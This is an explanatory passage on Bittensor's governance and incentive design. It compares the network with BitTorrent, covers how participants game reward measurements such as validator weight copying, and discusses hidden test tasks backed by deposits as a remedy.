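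Only a few people can change Bittensor's rules, although anyone can change the software they run themselves. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that one foundation operates all the computers that add records to the blockchain, the network's public ledger. A group called the Triumvirate has sole power to upgrade the blockchain. A co-founder has published a plan to decentralise the network fully by about December 2027. Until then, this small group can fix a flaw in the reward rules quickly, but participants have to trust it not to change the rules in its own favour.

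### Trading directly or paying for quality

A BitTorrent peer doesn't need a third party to judge what its partners send. It can count the data it receives and check each piece against a digital fingerprint that comes with the file. Each peer makes this check for its own benefit, and nobody else's pay depends on the result. BitThief and BitTyrant could exploit peers' generosity, but they couldn't pass off fake data as real.

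This simple scheme works only when both sides want something from each other at the same time. Seeds already have the whole file, so they need nothing from other peers, and newcomers have no pieces to offer yet. Direct exchange would work even less well for AI, since someone who needs a protein structure rarely has anything that the owner of a powerful computer wants. Tokens solve this problem because a miner can earn them by working for a stranger and spend them elsewhere.

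A network that rewards strangers for contributing has to measure their contributions, and people then try to raise the measurement. Bulletin boards that counted uploads received random text. Private file-sharing communities count the uploads that members report, which members can invent. Bittensor rewards validators for agreeing with each other, and the easiest way to agree is to copy.

The measurement is hardest to cheat when it comes from outside the group. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* gives the example of weather forecasting, where the outcome later becomes public. In Synthdata, an existing subnet, miners forecast price movements and validators score the forecasts once the real prices are known. For tasks without such an answer, the paper suggests occasionally giving validators work whose quality is already known. If one task in 100 is a hidden test, and a validator that skips its work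 fails every test, the fine for failing has to be more than 100 times the cost of doing one task honestly. The network would then need a deposit large enough to cover the fine and someone trustworthy to set the tests.
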